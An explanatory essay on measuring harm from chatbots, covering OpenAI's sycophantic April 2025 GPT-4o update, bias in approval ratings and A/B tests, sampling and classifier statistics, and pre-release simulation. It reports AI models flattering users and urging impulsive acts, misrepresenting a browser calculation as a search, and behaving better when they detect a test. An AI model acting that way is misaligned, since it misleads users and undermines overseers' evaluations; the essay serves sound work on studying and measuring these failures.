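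*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes the case of Adam Raine, a California teenager who signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork. In March 2025 he began talking with it about suicide, and he took his own life in April. A thumbs-up for homework help in 2024 could have been deserved, but it would have given no information about how ChatGPT would respond in those later conversations.

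A company can partly prepare for newcomers by recruiting a broader group of testers, but that doesn't solve the problem of changing habits. Even people in a perfect random sample of a chatbot's eventual users would not yet have begun to confide in it during their first week.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is the clearest case of a company regretting a release it made partly because users approved of the product. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains what happened.

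To update a model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of good answers. It then has the model answer many prompts, scores the answers with several *reward signals*, and adjusts the model to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and how much users like an answer. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also made changes involving fresher data and the model's memory of earlier conversations.

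Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI then put the model through its usual checks. Its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges this from thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use each version. But some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch said its behaviour felt "slightly off".

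OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good results. It chose to launch "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later said this was "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night as a quick fix, and on Monday it began returning everyone to an earlier version, which took about a day.

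Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the Times, add details that make the decision look worse. OpenAI's staff called the winning candidate HH. Four employees said users in the A/B test preferred its answers and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

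OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and were more worried about tone and style. Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion was separate from formal testing, but they give very different impressions of how much warning the company had.

The accounts also differ on the version that OpenAI restored. OpenAI said it had "more balanced responses". The Times reported that this version, called GG and released in late March, was sycophantic too, and that OpenAI kept it to avoid losing improvements in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic.

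Vocal users noticed HH's flattery at once, and their complaints helped get HH withdrawn within days. GG had been in use for about a month without a similar reversal. Public feedback may therefore work well against behaviour absurd enough to mock, such as telling a user that a "soggy cereal cafe" has potential, but less well against milder flattery.

It isn't known how much harm HH did. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. But those cases cover a much longer period than the few days HH was available, and cases collected by reporters can't show how often such crises happen or whether the chatbot caused them.

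Approval was also a misleading guide to safety later that year. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Experts the Times consulted agreed that it was safer, but some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A company that always released whichever model people liked more might have kept the riskier one.

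### Training on thumbs and releasing on them

OpenAI used thumbs ratings both to train the April update and to judge it in the A/B test. A company can make either mistake without the other. A model trained without thumbs ratings could still learn flattery from paid graders who enjoy agreement, and the company could still release it because users approved of it. A company that trains on thumbs ratings could still catch the flattery by testing for it before launch.

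Thumbs-up ratings are a much weaker release test when the model has also been trained on them. Training pushes the model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up, so a higher thumbs-up rate afterwards mostly confirms that the training worked. The rate would rise whether the model had learned to solve more problems or to praise more people.

An update that wins an approval test can be more likely to be sycophantic than the average candidate. Suppose 10 of every 100 candidate updates are noticeably sycophantic, and 80 percent of those beat the existing model on approval, compared with 50 percent of the others. The winners will include 8 sycophantic updates and 45 others, so the sycophantic share rises from 10 percent of candidates to about 15 percent of winners. The winners may still be more useful on average, which gives a company reason to run the test, but it needs another way to identify the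 sycophantic updates.

OpenAI's remedies dealt mainly with how it decides whether to release a model. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a launch, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It didn't say it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it described as often useful.

### Does comparing two versions cancel the bias?

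A defender of approval ratings can concede that the thumbs-up rate measures satisfaction badly and still trust it to show which of two versions is better, because the two groups in an A/B test start out alike and see the same buttons. Similarly, a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy can still show whether someone has lost weight.

The odds formula used earlier for Bing supports this up to a point. Let k be the ratio of satisfied users' likelihood of rating to dissatisfied users'. If k is the same for both versions, then

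observed odds for new ÷ observed odds for old = (true odds for new × k) ÷ (true odds for old × k) = true odds for new ÷ true odds for old

Despite the bias, the version with more satisfied users always gets the higher thumbs-up rate, so the company would choose the right version. The size of the gap in percentage points can still mislead. If satisfied users are five times as likely to rate as dissatisfied ones, an improvement in satisfaction from 50 to 55 percent appears as a rise in the thumbs-up rate from 83 to 86 percent.

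The defence fails if the new version changes who rates. Suppose 60 percent of conversations satisfy the user under both versions, and users of the old version rate 1 percent of conversations whether satisfied or not. The new version is more flattering, and its satisfied users rate 1.5 percent. For every million conversations with each version, the company would see:

| | Old version | New version |
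|---|---|---|
| Satisfying conversations | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| Thumbs-down | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Thumbs-up rate | 60% | 69% |

Approval has risen nine points, but satisfaction hasn't risen. With this many ratings, chance would typically produce a gap of only about 0.6 points, so the company would be confident of an improvement that doesn't exist. Random assignment makes the full groups of users comparable, but not the raters within them, because raters decide whether to click after trying their version.

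An analyst might notice that the number of ratings had grown by 30 percent and suspect that something other than satisfaction had changed. That is worth checking, but the counts alone can't confirm it. The new version would also have received 9,000 thumbs-up and 4,000 thumbs-down if satisfaction really had risen to 69 percent and everyone had become slightly more likely to rate, at 1.3 percent of conversations. To tell these cases apart, the company would need information about the conversations that nobody rated.

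Users who quit cause a similar problem in longer tests. If 60 percent of a version's users are satisfied and half of the dissatisfied ones quit after a week, 75 percent of those who remain will be satisfied, even though the number of satisfied users hasn't changed. A company can guard against this by counting everyone it originally assigned to each version, but it won't have ratings from users after they quit.

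Even when the selection bias cancels, the comparison still measures only approval. HH's users may have liked it better. If so, the A/B test measured their preferences correctly, and the company drew the wrong conclusion about safety. OpenAI didn't say how many ratings each version received, so outsiders can't tell whether flattery also made satisfied users more likely to leave a rating.

A comparison also depends on which version is the baseline. If OpenAI had tested an update against GG and found it no more sycophantic, the update could still have been too sycophantic to release.

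A/B tests are still worth running, because they can measure harm as well as approval. During early A/B tests of GPT-5, OpenAI measured sycophancy directly in real conversations, a method that doesn't depend on whether users click anything. It found 69 percent less sycophancy among free users and 75 percent less among paying users than with GPT-4o.

### What ratings are good for

Ratings are useful for showing that a problem exists. If a user gives a thumbs-down and comments that the chatbot invented a court case, an engineer can check the conversation. One confirmed example is enough to start fixing the problem, even if the user who reported it isn't typical. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so those conversations are a sensible place to look for bugs.

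Thumbs ratings can also give a quick warning of a fault. If thumbs-down clicks triple on Android phones in the hour after an update and stay level everywhere else, the update has probably broken something on Android, because the mix of users rarely changes that fast.

Reviewers also need to read some conversations with a thumbs-up, especially those on sensitive subjects, to find harm that people approve of. Long, emotional conversations that users rated highly would have been a good place to look for trouble with HH.

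Ratings can also help a company decide whether an update is worth trying on a small scale, provided the update has already passed separate checks for harm. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, and an update raises the rate of severe harm from 1 to 2 in 10,000 conversations. Over three days, a full release would cause about 3,000 extra cases, while a trial on 1 percent of conversations would cause about 30.

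A small release protects people only if someone checks for the harm. Those three days would provide 300,000 conversations with the new version. Detecting such a doubling requires 235,000, so classifiers or reviewers would have to examine most of the conversations. If the company tracked only approval, it could finish the trial with excellent ratings, expand the release and cause the other 2,970 cases anyway.

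The release should also be easy to reverse. OpenAI withdrew HH within days, but that couldn't undo an angry message a user had already sent on HH's advice. When a release could cause harm that can't be undone, being able to restore the old model doesn't justify releasing carelessly, though it is a reason to stop early.

OpenAI also said in May 2025 that it would sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which users interested in giving feedback could try a model before launch. Such a phase might well have caught HH, because vocal users objected to it so quickly. But it again relies on volunteers, so it is much better for discovering problems than for estimating how common they are.

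Volunteers can use chatbots quite differently from other people. Hicke and Tomlinson compared light users, those active on ten days or fewer, in WildChat, a collection of volunteers' chat logs, with light users of Bing Copilot. Programming made up 14.5 percent of the WildChat group's conversations and 5.1 percent of the Copilot group's. Creative writing made up 21.6 and 3.5 percent, and travel made up 0.6 and 3.2 percent. Some of the gap must come from differences between the products, and WildChat includes automated use. Still, Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat doesn't represent typical users. A company's alpha testers could be unusual in the same way.

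### What OpenAI checks before release now

OpenAI publishes system cards, which are reports on the safety testing of new models. In the cards published since the GPT-4o update, OpenAI describes a growing set of checks that don't depend on approval.

In August 2025, the GPT-5 card reported that recent models passed the standard tests for forbidden content almost perfectly, so OpenAI introduced harder tests modelled on real conversations. In October, OpenAI added tests for replies about mental health and for *emotional reliance* (unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT). Language models grade the answers, so a reply can't pass merely because users would enjoy it.

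These checks don't automatically stop a launch. In November 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the version it replaced. Early measurements from real use also suggested a decline, though with low statistical confidence. OpenAI released the model and disclosed the result.

In August 2026, OpenAI published its first tests designed specifically for users under 18. It also said it ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because people use those most. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, covers teenagers' safety in six areas, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance. It also reports on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger. Astra did at least as well as its predecessor across the safety tests.

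OpenAI builds these tests from difficult cases, so the results can't show how often a model will fail in ordinary use, according to the Astra card. OpenAI developed deployment simulation to estimate that rate. The new model is given a past conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply, which another model checks for problems. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes tests on about 1.3 million conversations. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so the forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might have been 15 in 100,000.

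*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the full results. Where the rate of a problem changed by at least half between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, and the hard tests did so in 7. But overall, the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21, for a form of cheating in which the model used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search.

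OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) used the method to predict that forbidden replies about mental health would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 percent of turns, and that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 percent. OpenAI judged the increase acceptable because the rate was still low. At ChatGPT's July 2025 volume of 2.6 billion messages a day, even 0.02 percent would be about half a million replies daily. This figure is only a rough guide to harm, because the forecast covers one model without the product's other safeguards and counts breaches of every severity.

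OpenAI says the simulation also can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so the company still needs people to attack the model and look deliberately for severe problems.

Deployment simulation replays conversations people had with the previous model, so it also assumes that earlier users resemble later ones. That assumption held up fairly well for GPT-5.4. If the simulation had reproduced ChatGPT's software perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. But ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users, and the two models were only months apart. A new product's first preview provides much less evidence about later users.

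The simulation also excludes current users who don't let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, as well as everything said in Temporary Chat, which people might choose for the subjects they least want anyone to see.

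## Sampling conversations to estimate how often harm occurs

A company with a chatbot already in use can estimate how often harm occurs by drawing conversations at random from its logs, whether or not users rated them, and asking reviewers to judge each one against a written definition of harm. Because the sample is random, the result doesn't depend on which users chose to leave a rating. However, reviewers see only the transcript, so they will miss harm that happens after the conversation ends.

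The definition of harm needs enough detail for two people grading independently to reach the same verdict. The grading guide in *Who's in Charge?*, the study of Claude conversations, provides some of this detail through examples. In one, a user claims to predict the price of Bitcoin from the phases of the moon with 85 percent accuracy and wants to invest their life savings. If the chatbot calls the accuracy "really impressive", the conversation counts as severe reality distortion. False claims don't count if the user is knowingly role-playing.

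Even experts disagree about such cases. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies to people in distress agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time. A company can have two people judge each serious case and publish how often they disagree.

Social media companies have published rates of this kind for years. In April 2021, YouTube introduced its violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. It estimates the rate by having reviewers judge a sample. The rate for the last quarter of 2020 was 0.16 to 0.18 percent. Facebook had reported a few months earlier that hate speech made up 0.10 to 0.11 percent of content views. Both companies count views because a post that many people see does more damage than one that nobody sees. They also judge posts against their own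 rules, so a change in the rules can change the rate even if people post the same things.

### Reading conversations at random

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations in a month and 1,000 of them are severely harmful, or 1 in 10,000. The company wants to estimate this rate.

In a *simple random sample*, every conversation has the same chance of selection. If reviewers read 10,000 conversations, each conversation they read represents 1,000, and they will find one harmful case on average. They have a 37 percent chance of finding none, which would lead the company to estimate zero harmful conversations, a 37 percent chance of finding one, which would give the correct estimate of 1,000, and a 26 percent chance of finding more, which would give an estimate of at least 2,000. Even the correct estimate would have a 95 percent confidence interval from 25 to about 5,600.

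This method works well for common problems. If 5 percent of conversations contained a factual error, the same 10,000 would include about 500 such conversations, and the estimate would be accurate to within about 0.4 percentage points. But reviewers would have to read about 450,000 conversations to find even 45 severely harmful ones, which would take 15,000 hours at two minutes each.

### Reading more of the suspicious ones

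Reviewers can use a classifier to decide where to look. Suppose it flags 100,000 of the 10 million conversations, including 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones. More than 99 percent of its flags are false alarms, but a flagged conversation is 90 times as likely to be harmful as the average one.

*Stratified sampling* divides the population into groups, called strata, and samples each separately. Here the company could ask reviewers to read 5,000 flagged conversations and 5,000 unflagged ones.

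| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100,000 | 9,900,000 |
| Harmful conversations (unknown to the company) | 900 | 100 |
| Conversations reviewed | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,980 |
| Harmful cases found, on average | 45 | 0.05 |

If the company simply pooled the results, it would find 45 harmful cases in 10,000 conversations and report a rate of 0.45 percent, which is 45 times too high. It has to allow for having deliberately read more of the suspicious conversations. The statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general method in 1952:

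estimated number of harmful conversations = sum of (1 ÷ π) over the harmful conversations found

Here π is a conversation's probability of selection. Each harmful case from the flagged group counts as 20, and each one from the unflagged group counts as 1,980. The 45 harmful cases from the flagged group therefore give an estimate of 900 harmful conversations in that group.

This works because a harmful conversation with probability π of entering the sample adds 1 ÷ π to the total if it is sampled, so it adds 1 on average. The total therefore equals the true number of harmful conversations, on average, whatever probabilities the company chose.

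The company has to know each conversation's probability of being sampled, and none of these probabilities can be zero. Thumbs ratings fail the first condition because nobody knows how likely each user was to click. Reading only flagged conversations fails the second because unflagged ones have no chance of being sampled, so no weighting can recover the 100 harmful conversations that the classifier missed.

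From the 5,000 flagged conversations, the company would estimate that the flagged group contains 900 harmful ones, give or take about 260, which is far more precise than the estimate from the simple random sample. Harm in the unflagged group is harder to estimate. Reviewers have a 95 percent chance of finding none in the 5,000 conversations sampled there, and by the rule of three, that result would still allow for up to about 5,900 harmful ones among the 9.9 million.

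The overall estimate also moves in large jumps. About 95 percent of the time it is near 900, which is slightly too low, and about 5 percent of the time a single harmful case in the unflagged group pushes it to around 2,900. These average out to 1,000. Wrongly labelling one unflagged conversation as harmful would also add 1,980 to the estimate, so it makes sense to have several people check any harmful case found in that group.

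### Finding what the classifier missed

One remedy is to review fewer flagged conversations and more unflagged ones. The most accurate split of 10,000 reviews assigns only about 2,300 to flagged conversations and 7,700 to unflagged ones, even though reviewers will find nearly all the harm in the flagged group. The unflagged group needs more reviews because each harmful conversation found there represents many others that nobody reviewed.

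Another option is to use the classifier's score instead of a yes or no. Most classifiers can score how suspicious a conversation looks, and conversations just below the flagging threshold are more likely to be harmful than those with low scores. Suppose 400,000 of the unflagged conversations have middling scores and contain 90 of the 100 missed cases, while the other 9.5 million contain 10. Reviewers could then read 4,000 flagged conversations, 2,000 with middling scores and 4,000 with low ones.

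The table compares the designs, each with 10,000 reviews. The standard error is the typical size of the error in the estimated total.

| Design | Standard error | Harm still possible in the lowest-scoring group if reviewers find none there |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 1,000 | 3,000 (all conversations) |
| 5,000 flagged, 5,000 unflagged | 465 | 5,900 |
| 2,300 flagged, 7,700 unflagged | 410 | 3,900 |
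| 4,000 flagged, 2,000 middling, 4,000 low | 250 | 7,100 |

The graded scores make the typical error much smaller, provided the classifier ranks conversations well. They don't help with a kind of harm the classifier can't recognise, which would get low scores. Only reading more low-scoring conversations can rule that out. Lowering the 7,100 to 1,000 would require reading about 28,500 of them and finding no harm in any.

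If running the classifier on all 10 million conversations costs too much, the company can use *two-phase sampling*. It first draws 1 million conversations at random and runs the classifier on them. If the sample is typical, the classifier flags 10,000 conversations, including 90 harmful ones. Reviewers then read 5,000 of the flagged conversations and 5,000 of the rest. A conversation that the classifier would flag has a 1 in 10 chance of entering the first sample and then a 1 in 2 chance of reaching a reviewer, or 1 in 20 overall, the same as before. The overall chance for any other conversation is also unchanged, at 1 in 1,980, so the estimate is almost exactly as precise as when the classifier ran on everything.

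Strata can be based on anything the company has recorded, including thumbs ratings. Reviewers could read more of the conversations rated thumbs-down, or more of the emotional ones rated thumbs-up, without biasing the estimate, because the weights correct for the oversampling.

However, weak clues to harm add little precision. OpenAI has used AI judges to search for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, and found that its models were roughly twice as likely to break its rules for their behavior in these conversations. If a tenth of conversations fit that description, sampling them more often, even at the best possible rate, would reduce the variance of the estimate by only about 1 percent. The search may still find unforeseen kinds of failure, but it is badly suited to cases in which a chatbot pleases users by confirming their delusions.

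### Correcting a classifier's count

A company might prefer to count harmful conversations using the classifier alone, without reviewers. Two numbers describe how well the classifier does this: *sensitivity*, the share of harmful conversations it flags, and *specificity*, the share of harmless ones it doesn't flag.

Suppose a classifier flags 90 percent of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. Among the 10 million conversations, it flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones and about 100,000 harmless ones. It therefore flags about 1 percent of all conversations, although only 0.01 percent are harmful. OpenAI compares its search for conversations about mental health emergencies to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

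In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests. The flagged rate is made up of correct flags and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a flagged rate of 1.0089 percent, this is (0.010089 − 0.01) ÷ 0.89, or 0.0001, which is the right answer.

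When harm is rare, the correction requires knowing the specificity almost exactly. If the company believed the specificity was 99 percent but it was 98.99 percent, the corrected rate would be 0.021 percent, more than double the true rate. If it was 99.01 percent, the corrected rate would be slightly below zero. To measure specificity to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to check about 3.8 million harmless conversations, far more than they would need to read to measure the harm directly.

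Trends are also hard to see. If severe harm doubled, the flagged rate would rise only from 1.009 to 1.018 percent, and a small change in what people talk about could easily hide that increase. The correction is much more useful for common problems. If 10 percent of conversations had some fault, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the specificity would make almost no difference to the estimate.

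Reading a sample of flagged conversations avoids the problem because it directly measures how many flags are correct. The company doesn't need to know the specificity.

### What Anthropic measured in 1.5 million conversations

The researchers who studied Claude's thumbs ratings also randomly sampled 1,499,397 interactions from consumer traffic between 12 and 19 December 2025. They used the same two steps as before. The small screening model passed 110,233 of these, or 7.35 percent, to Claude Opus 4.5 for grading.

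Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic reports severe value judgement distortion potential in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and severe action distortion potential in about 1 in 6,000. Mild cases of each were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, as the researchers illustrate, about 76,000 would have severe reality distortion potential.

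About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion, as did roughly 5 percent of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1 percent for software development, which came up in about 40 percent of conversations. Sampling separately from topics like relationships would therefore be a good way to measure these harms more precisely.

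The 0.076 percent represents about 1,140 conversations, and the sample is large enough that the margin of sampling error is only about 0.004 percentage points either way. The accuracy of the estimate depends mainly on whether the classifier was right about those conversations, and no person read them to check. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic's automated tools processed the transcripts, and the researchers saw only totals and summaries.

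The researchers validated the classifier on 50 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. One person graded each conversation on seven scales (the three kinds of distortion and four related risk factors), giving 350 judgements. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same grade as the person 74 percent of the time and came within one level 96 percent of the time.

The second figure, though high, is weak evidence of how well the classifier handles severe cases. On the four-level scale from none to severe, a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every grade except severe. It would score very well on ordinary conversations while missing every severe one. Calling a moderate case severe also counts as agreement within one level.

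That kind of error could inflate the severe rate considerably, because moderate cases are more common. In Anthropic's chart, about 1 in 245 conversations has moderate reality distortion potential, or roughly 408 in every 100,000, compared with 76 severe. If Claude had rated just a tenth of 408 truly moderate cases as severe, about 41 of the 76 severe cases would actually be moderate.

The validation set is also far too small to measure rare false alarms. Even if the classifier had matched the person on all 50 conversations for reality distortion, its error rate could still have been as high as about 6 percent, and an error rate of only 0.05 percent would account for most of the 0.076 percent. The researchers deliberately included many conversations that looked severe. This is a sensible way to test a classifier on hard cases, but it makes the overall agreement a poor guide to how the classifier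 performs on random traffic.

Other errors push the estimate down. When the researchers ran both models on 5,000 rated conversations, the small screening model excluded about 12 percent of those that the larger model graded moderate or severe for some kind of distortion. If it missed the same share of severe reality distortion, correcting for this would raise the estimated rate from 0.076 to 0.086 percent. It probably missed a smaller share, because it was better at keeping serious cases than mild ones, but rated conversations may not resemble random ones.

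I would trust the comparison between topics more than the exact rate. False alarms spread evenly across topics couldn't make relationship conversations look many times riskier than programming ones, but a classifier that overreacts to emotional language could exaggerate the gap.

Reading a modest number of conversations would improve the estimate a lot. Suppose reviewers read 300 of the 1,140 severe cases, chosen at random, and confirmed 60 percent, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. The estimate would fall to about 0.046 percent. Reviewers would also have to read some of the conversations that the classifier graded lower or the screen excluded, to estimate how many severe cases those steps had missed.

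The sample also covers only one week. In their study of deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues found that the rates of many kinds of misbehaviour varied more over the life of a single OpenAI model than they typically did between successive models. Updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this. Still, a company that wants an annual rate should sample throughout the year.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

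In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many people show signs of serious distress when using ChatGPT.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The Claude study puts ChatGPT's weekly users at over 800 million, so these percentages correspond to roughly 560,000 people a week showing possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million showing signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI warned that these conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

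These figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 0.076 percent, which is a share of conversations. A person counts among the 0.07 percent if any of their messages that week showed signs of psychosis or mania, so the share of users is higher than the share of messages. If the average user sends 25 messages a week, the two figures imply that people with such signs sent an average of three or four messages containing them. The same calculation doesn't work for suicide, because the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also covers implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

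The weekly figures also don't show how many people are affected in a year. The yearly figure would be 0.15 percent of users if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, and almost 8 percent if they were different people every week. The true figure must be somewhere between, but OpenAI would have to follow users over time to find it.

More importantly, OpenAI counted distressed people, not harmful replies. Someone who tells ChatGPT that they are planning suicide may get a reply that helps keep them alive. Estimating the rate of harmful interactions requires knowing how often ChatGPT responded badly, but OpenAI said only that an update had cut the rate of undesirable responses by 65 percent for mental health and for suicide, and by about 80 percent for emotional reliance. Those percentages don't show how common bad responses were before or after the update, because a 65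 percent reduction could be a fall from 10 percent to 3.5 percent or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent.

OpenAI also reported that the new model met its standards in 91 percent of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent, but the test used deliberately difficult cases rather than a sample of ordinary use.

In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but didn't update the estimates. The nearest thing to an update is in the paper by Williams and colleagues, which reports how often real replies from GPT-5.4 broke OpenAI's rules, as judged by another model. For every 100,000 replies, there were 5.2 violations concerning mental health, 3.7 concerning self-harm and 32.1 concerning emotional reliance. The emotional reliance figure had risen from 12.6 under GPT-5.2, the earlier model the paper used for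 comparison. These figures are closer to a harmful-interaction rate because they count what the chatbot did.

OpenAI found suicidal signs in 50 of every 100,000 messages, and 3.7 violations per 100,000 replies would be about 7 percent of that. This 7 percent can't be used as the failure rate among suicidal users, because the figures come from different models, months and graders, and a reply can break the rules on self-harm when the user has shown no suicidal signs. It is still a reason to measure that rate properly.

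### Estimating harm before release

A company can't sample conversations with a model that nobody has used, so OpenAI's deployment simulation, described earlier, replays old conversations with the new model to forecast how often harm will occur. After release, OpenAI can run the same automated checks on real replies to see how accurate the forecast was.

Replayed conversations have a big advantage over test questions because models can't easily distinguish them from real use. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations were tests, it classified as tests about 5 percent of real conversations, about 5 percent of replayed ones, and at least 98.9 percent of those from several traditional tests. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would with the public.

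The method did less well on emotional reliance. It forecast 10.6 violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, slightly fewer than its predecessor's 12.6, but the real rate was three times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation's software and ChatGPT's. Because the method replays one reply at a time, it could also miss attachment that users form over many replies from the new model, although simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts in the team's early experiments.

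The paper suggests stratified sampling for the very rare failures that the simulation is likely to miss. OpenAI could replay more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling, as in the worked example. The earlier model's failures are a natural guide to which conversations look risky, but the new model may fail in different ones, so the company would still need to replay plenty of conversations that look harmless.

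Jones and colleagues instead forecast rare behaviour by extrapolating from small tests. Suppose a company tests 1,000 queries and estimates the chance that the model gives a harmful answer to each. It finds that 100 queries have at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, 10 have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance, and one has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Each tenfold drop in the number of queries comes with a tenfold rise in risk. If that pattern continues, the riskiest of 100,000 queries will get a harmful answer about 1 time in 100.

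Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to a transformed version of these probabilities. They assume that the public's queries will come from the same mix as the test queries. Their forecasts concern the riskiest queries rather than the share of all conversations that go wrong. A company could use their method to decide whether to look harder for a failure, and use replay to estimate how often ordinary users will encounter one.

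### Privacy and outside auditors

Random sampling means that strangers may read the conversations of users who never complained or asked for help. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing content among millions of ChatGPT messages. Sarah, who did this work, felt as though she read people's diaries for a living.

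Measuring harm takes much less reading than finding everyone who needs help. The 10,000 reviews in the worked example would take about 330 hours, or a month's work for two people. A company can remove names before anyone reads a conversation, but a detailed account of an affair or an illness may still identify someone. Stratified sampling makes the intrusion on users' privacy more uneven because it deliberately directs reviewers to the most sensitive conversations.

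Asking users for permission seems fairer, but it brings back volunteer bias if people with something to hide refuse. OpenAI's simulation already leaves out Temporary Chats and users who opt out. Suppose 5 percent of conversations are excluded and are ten times as likely to be harmful as the rest. They would contain about a third of all the harm, and the true rate would be 45 percent higher than the measured rate. Anthropic's approach of letting only classifiers process the text avoids some of these objections, but it leaves nobody able to confirm that the classifiers are right.

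Outsiders currently must rely mostly on what companies choose to publish. WildChat, the public collection of volunteers' chat logs, is a partial alternative. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of its conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the resulting estimates of how often problems occur with the real rates in ChatGPT. For three of the GPT-5 models, the estimates were off by a factor of about three on average. They were far less accurate for problems that arise when a model uses tools or carries out long tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

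That is surprisingly good for conversations from 2023 and 2024, and it gives outsiders a way to compare models from different companies. But an error of a factor of three is too large for checking whether a company has kept severe harm below a fixed ceiling. About two thirds of the conversations also had at most two user messages, so they can't show much about dependence that develops over weeks. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, could check their estimates only because they had private data that outsiders lack.

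An outside auditor could do better with access to the logs. The auditor would need to draw the sample, or at least choose the random numbers that determine it, so that the company couldn't pick the conversations. The auditor would also need a count of everything the company had left out, and permission to read some conversations on the company's own computers. In a partial precedent from social media, Meta hired the accounting firm EY to assess the figures in its report on harmful content, including its estimates of how often people see such content, and published the result in 2022. Accountants may be well qualified to check a sampling procedure, but they would need clinicians to judge whether a reply to a suicidal user was safe.

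A recent dispute shows that outsiders can't settle some questions without the logs. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), from the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, reports on tests with more than 4,000 prompts. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parental alert arrived. OpenAI replied that the tests didn't accurately reflect its safeguards, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report that drew on Reuters. It said linking accounts and activating alerts can take several hours, and most of the tests may have finished before then. Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked long enough and none had produced a timely alert.

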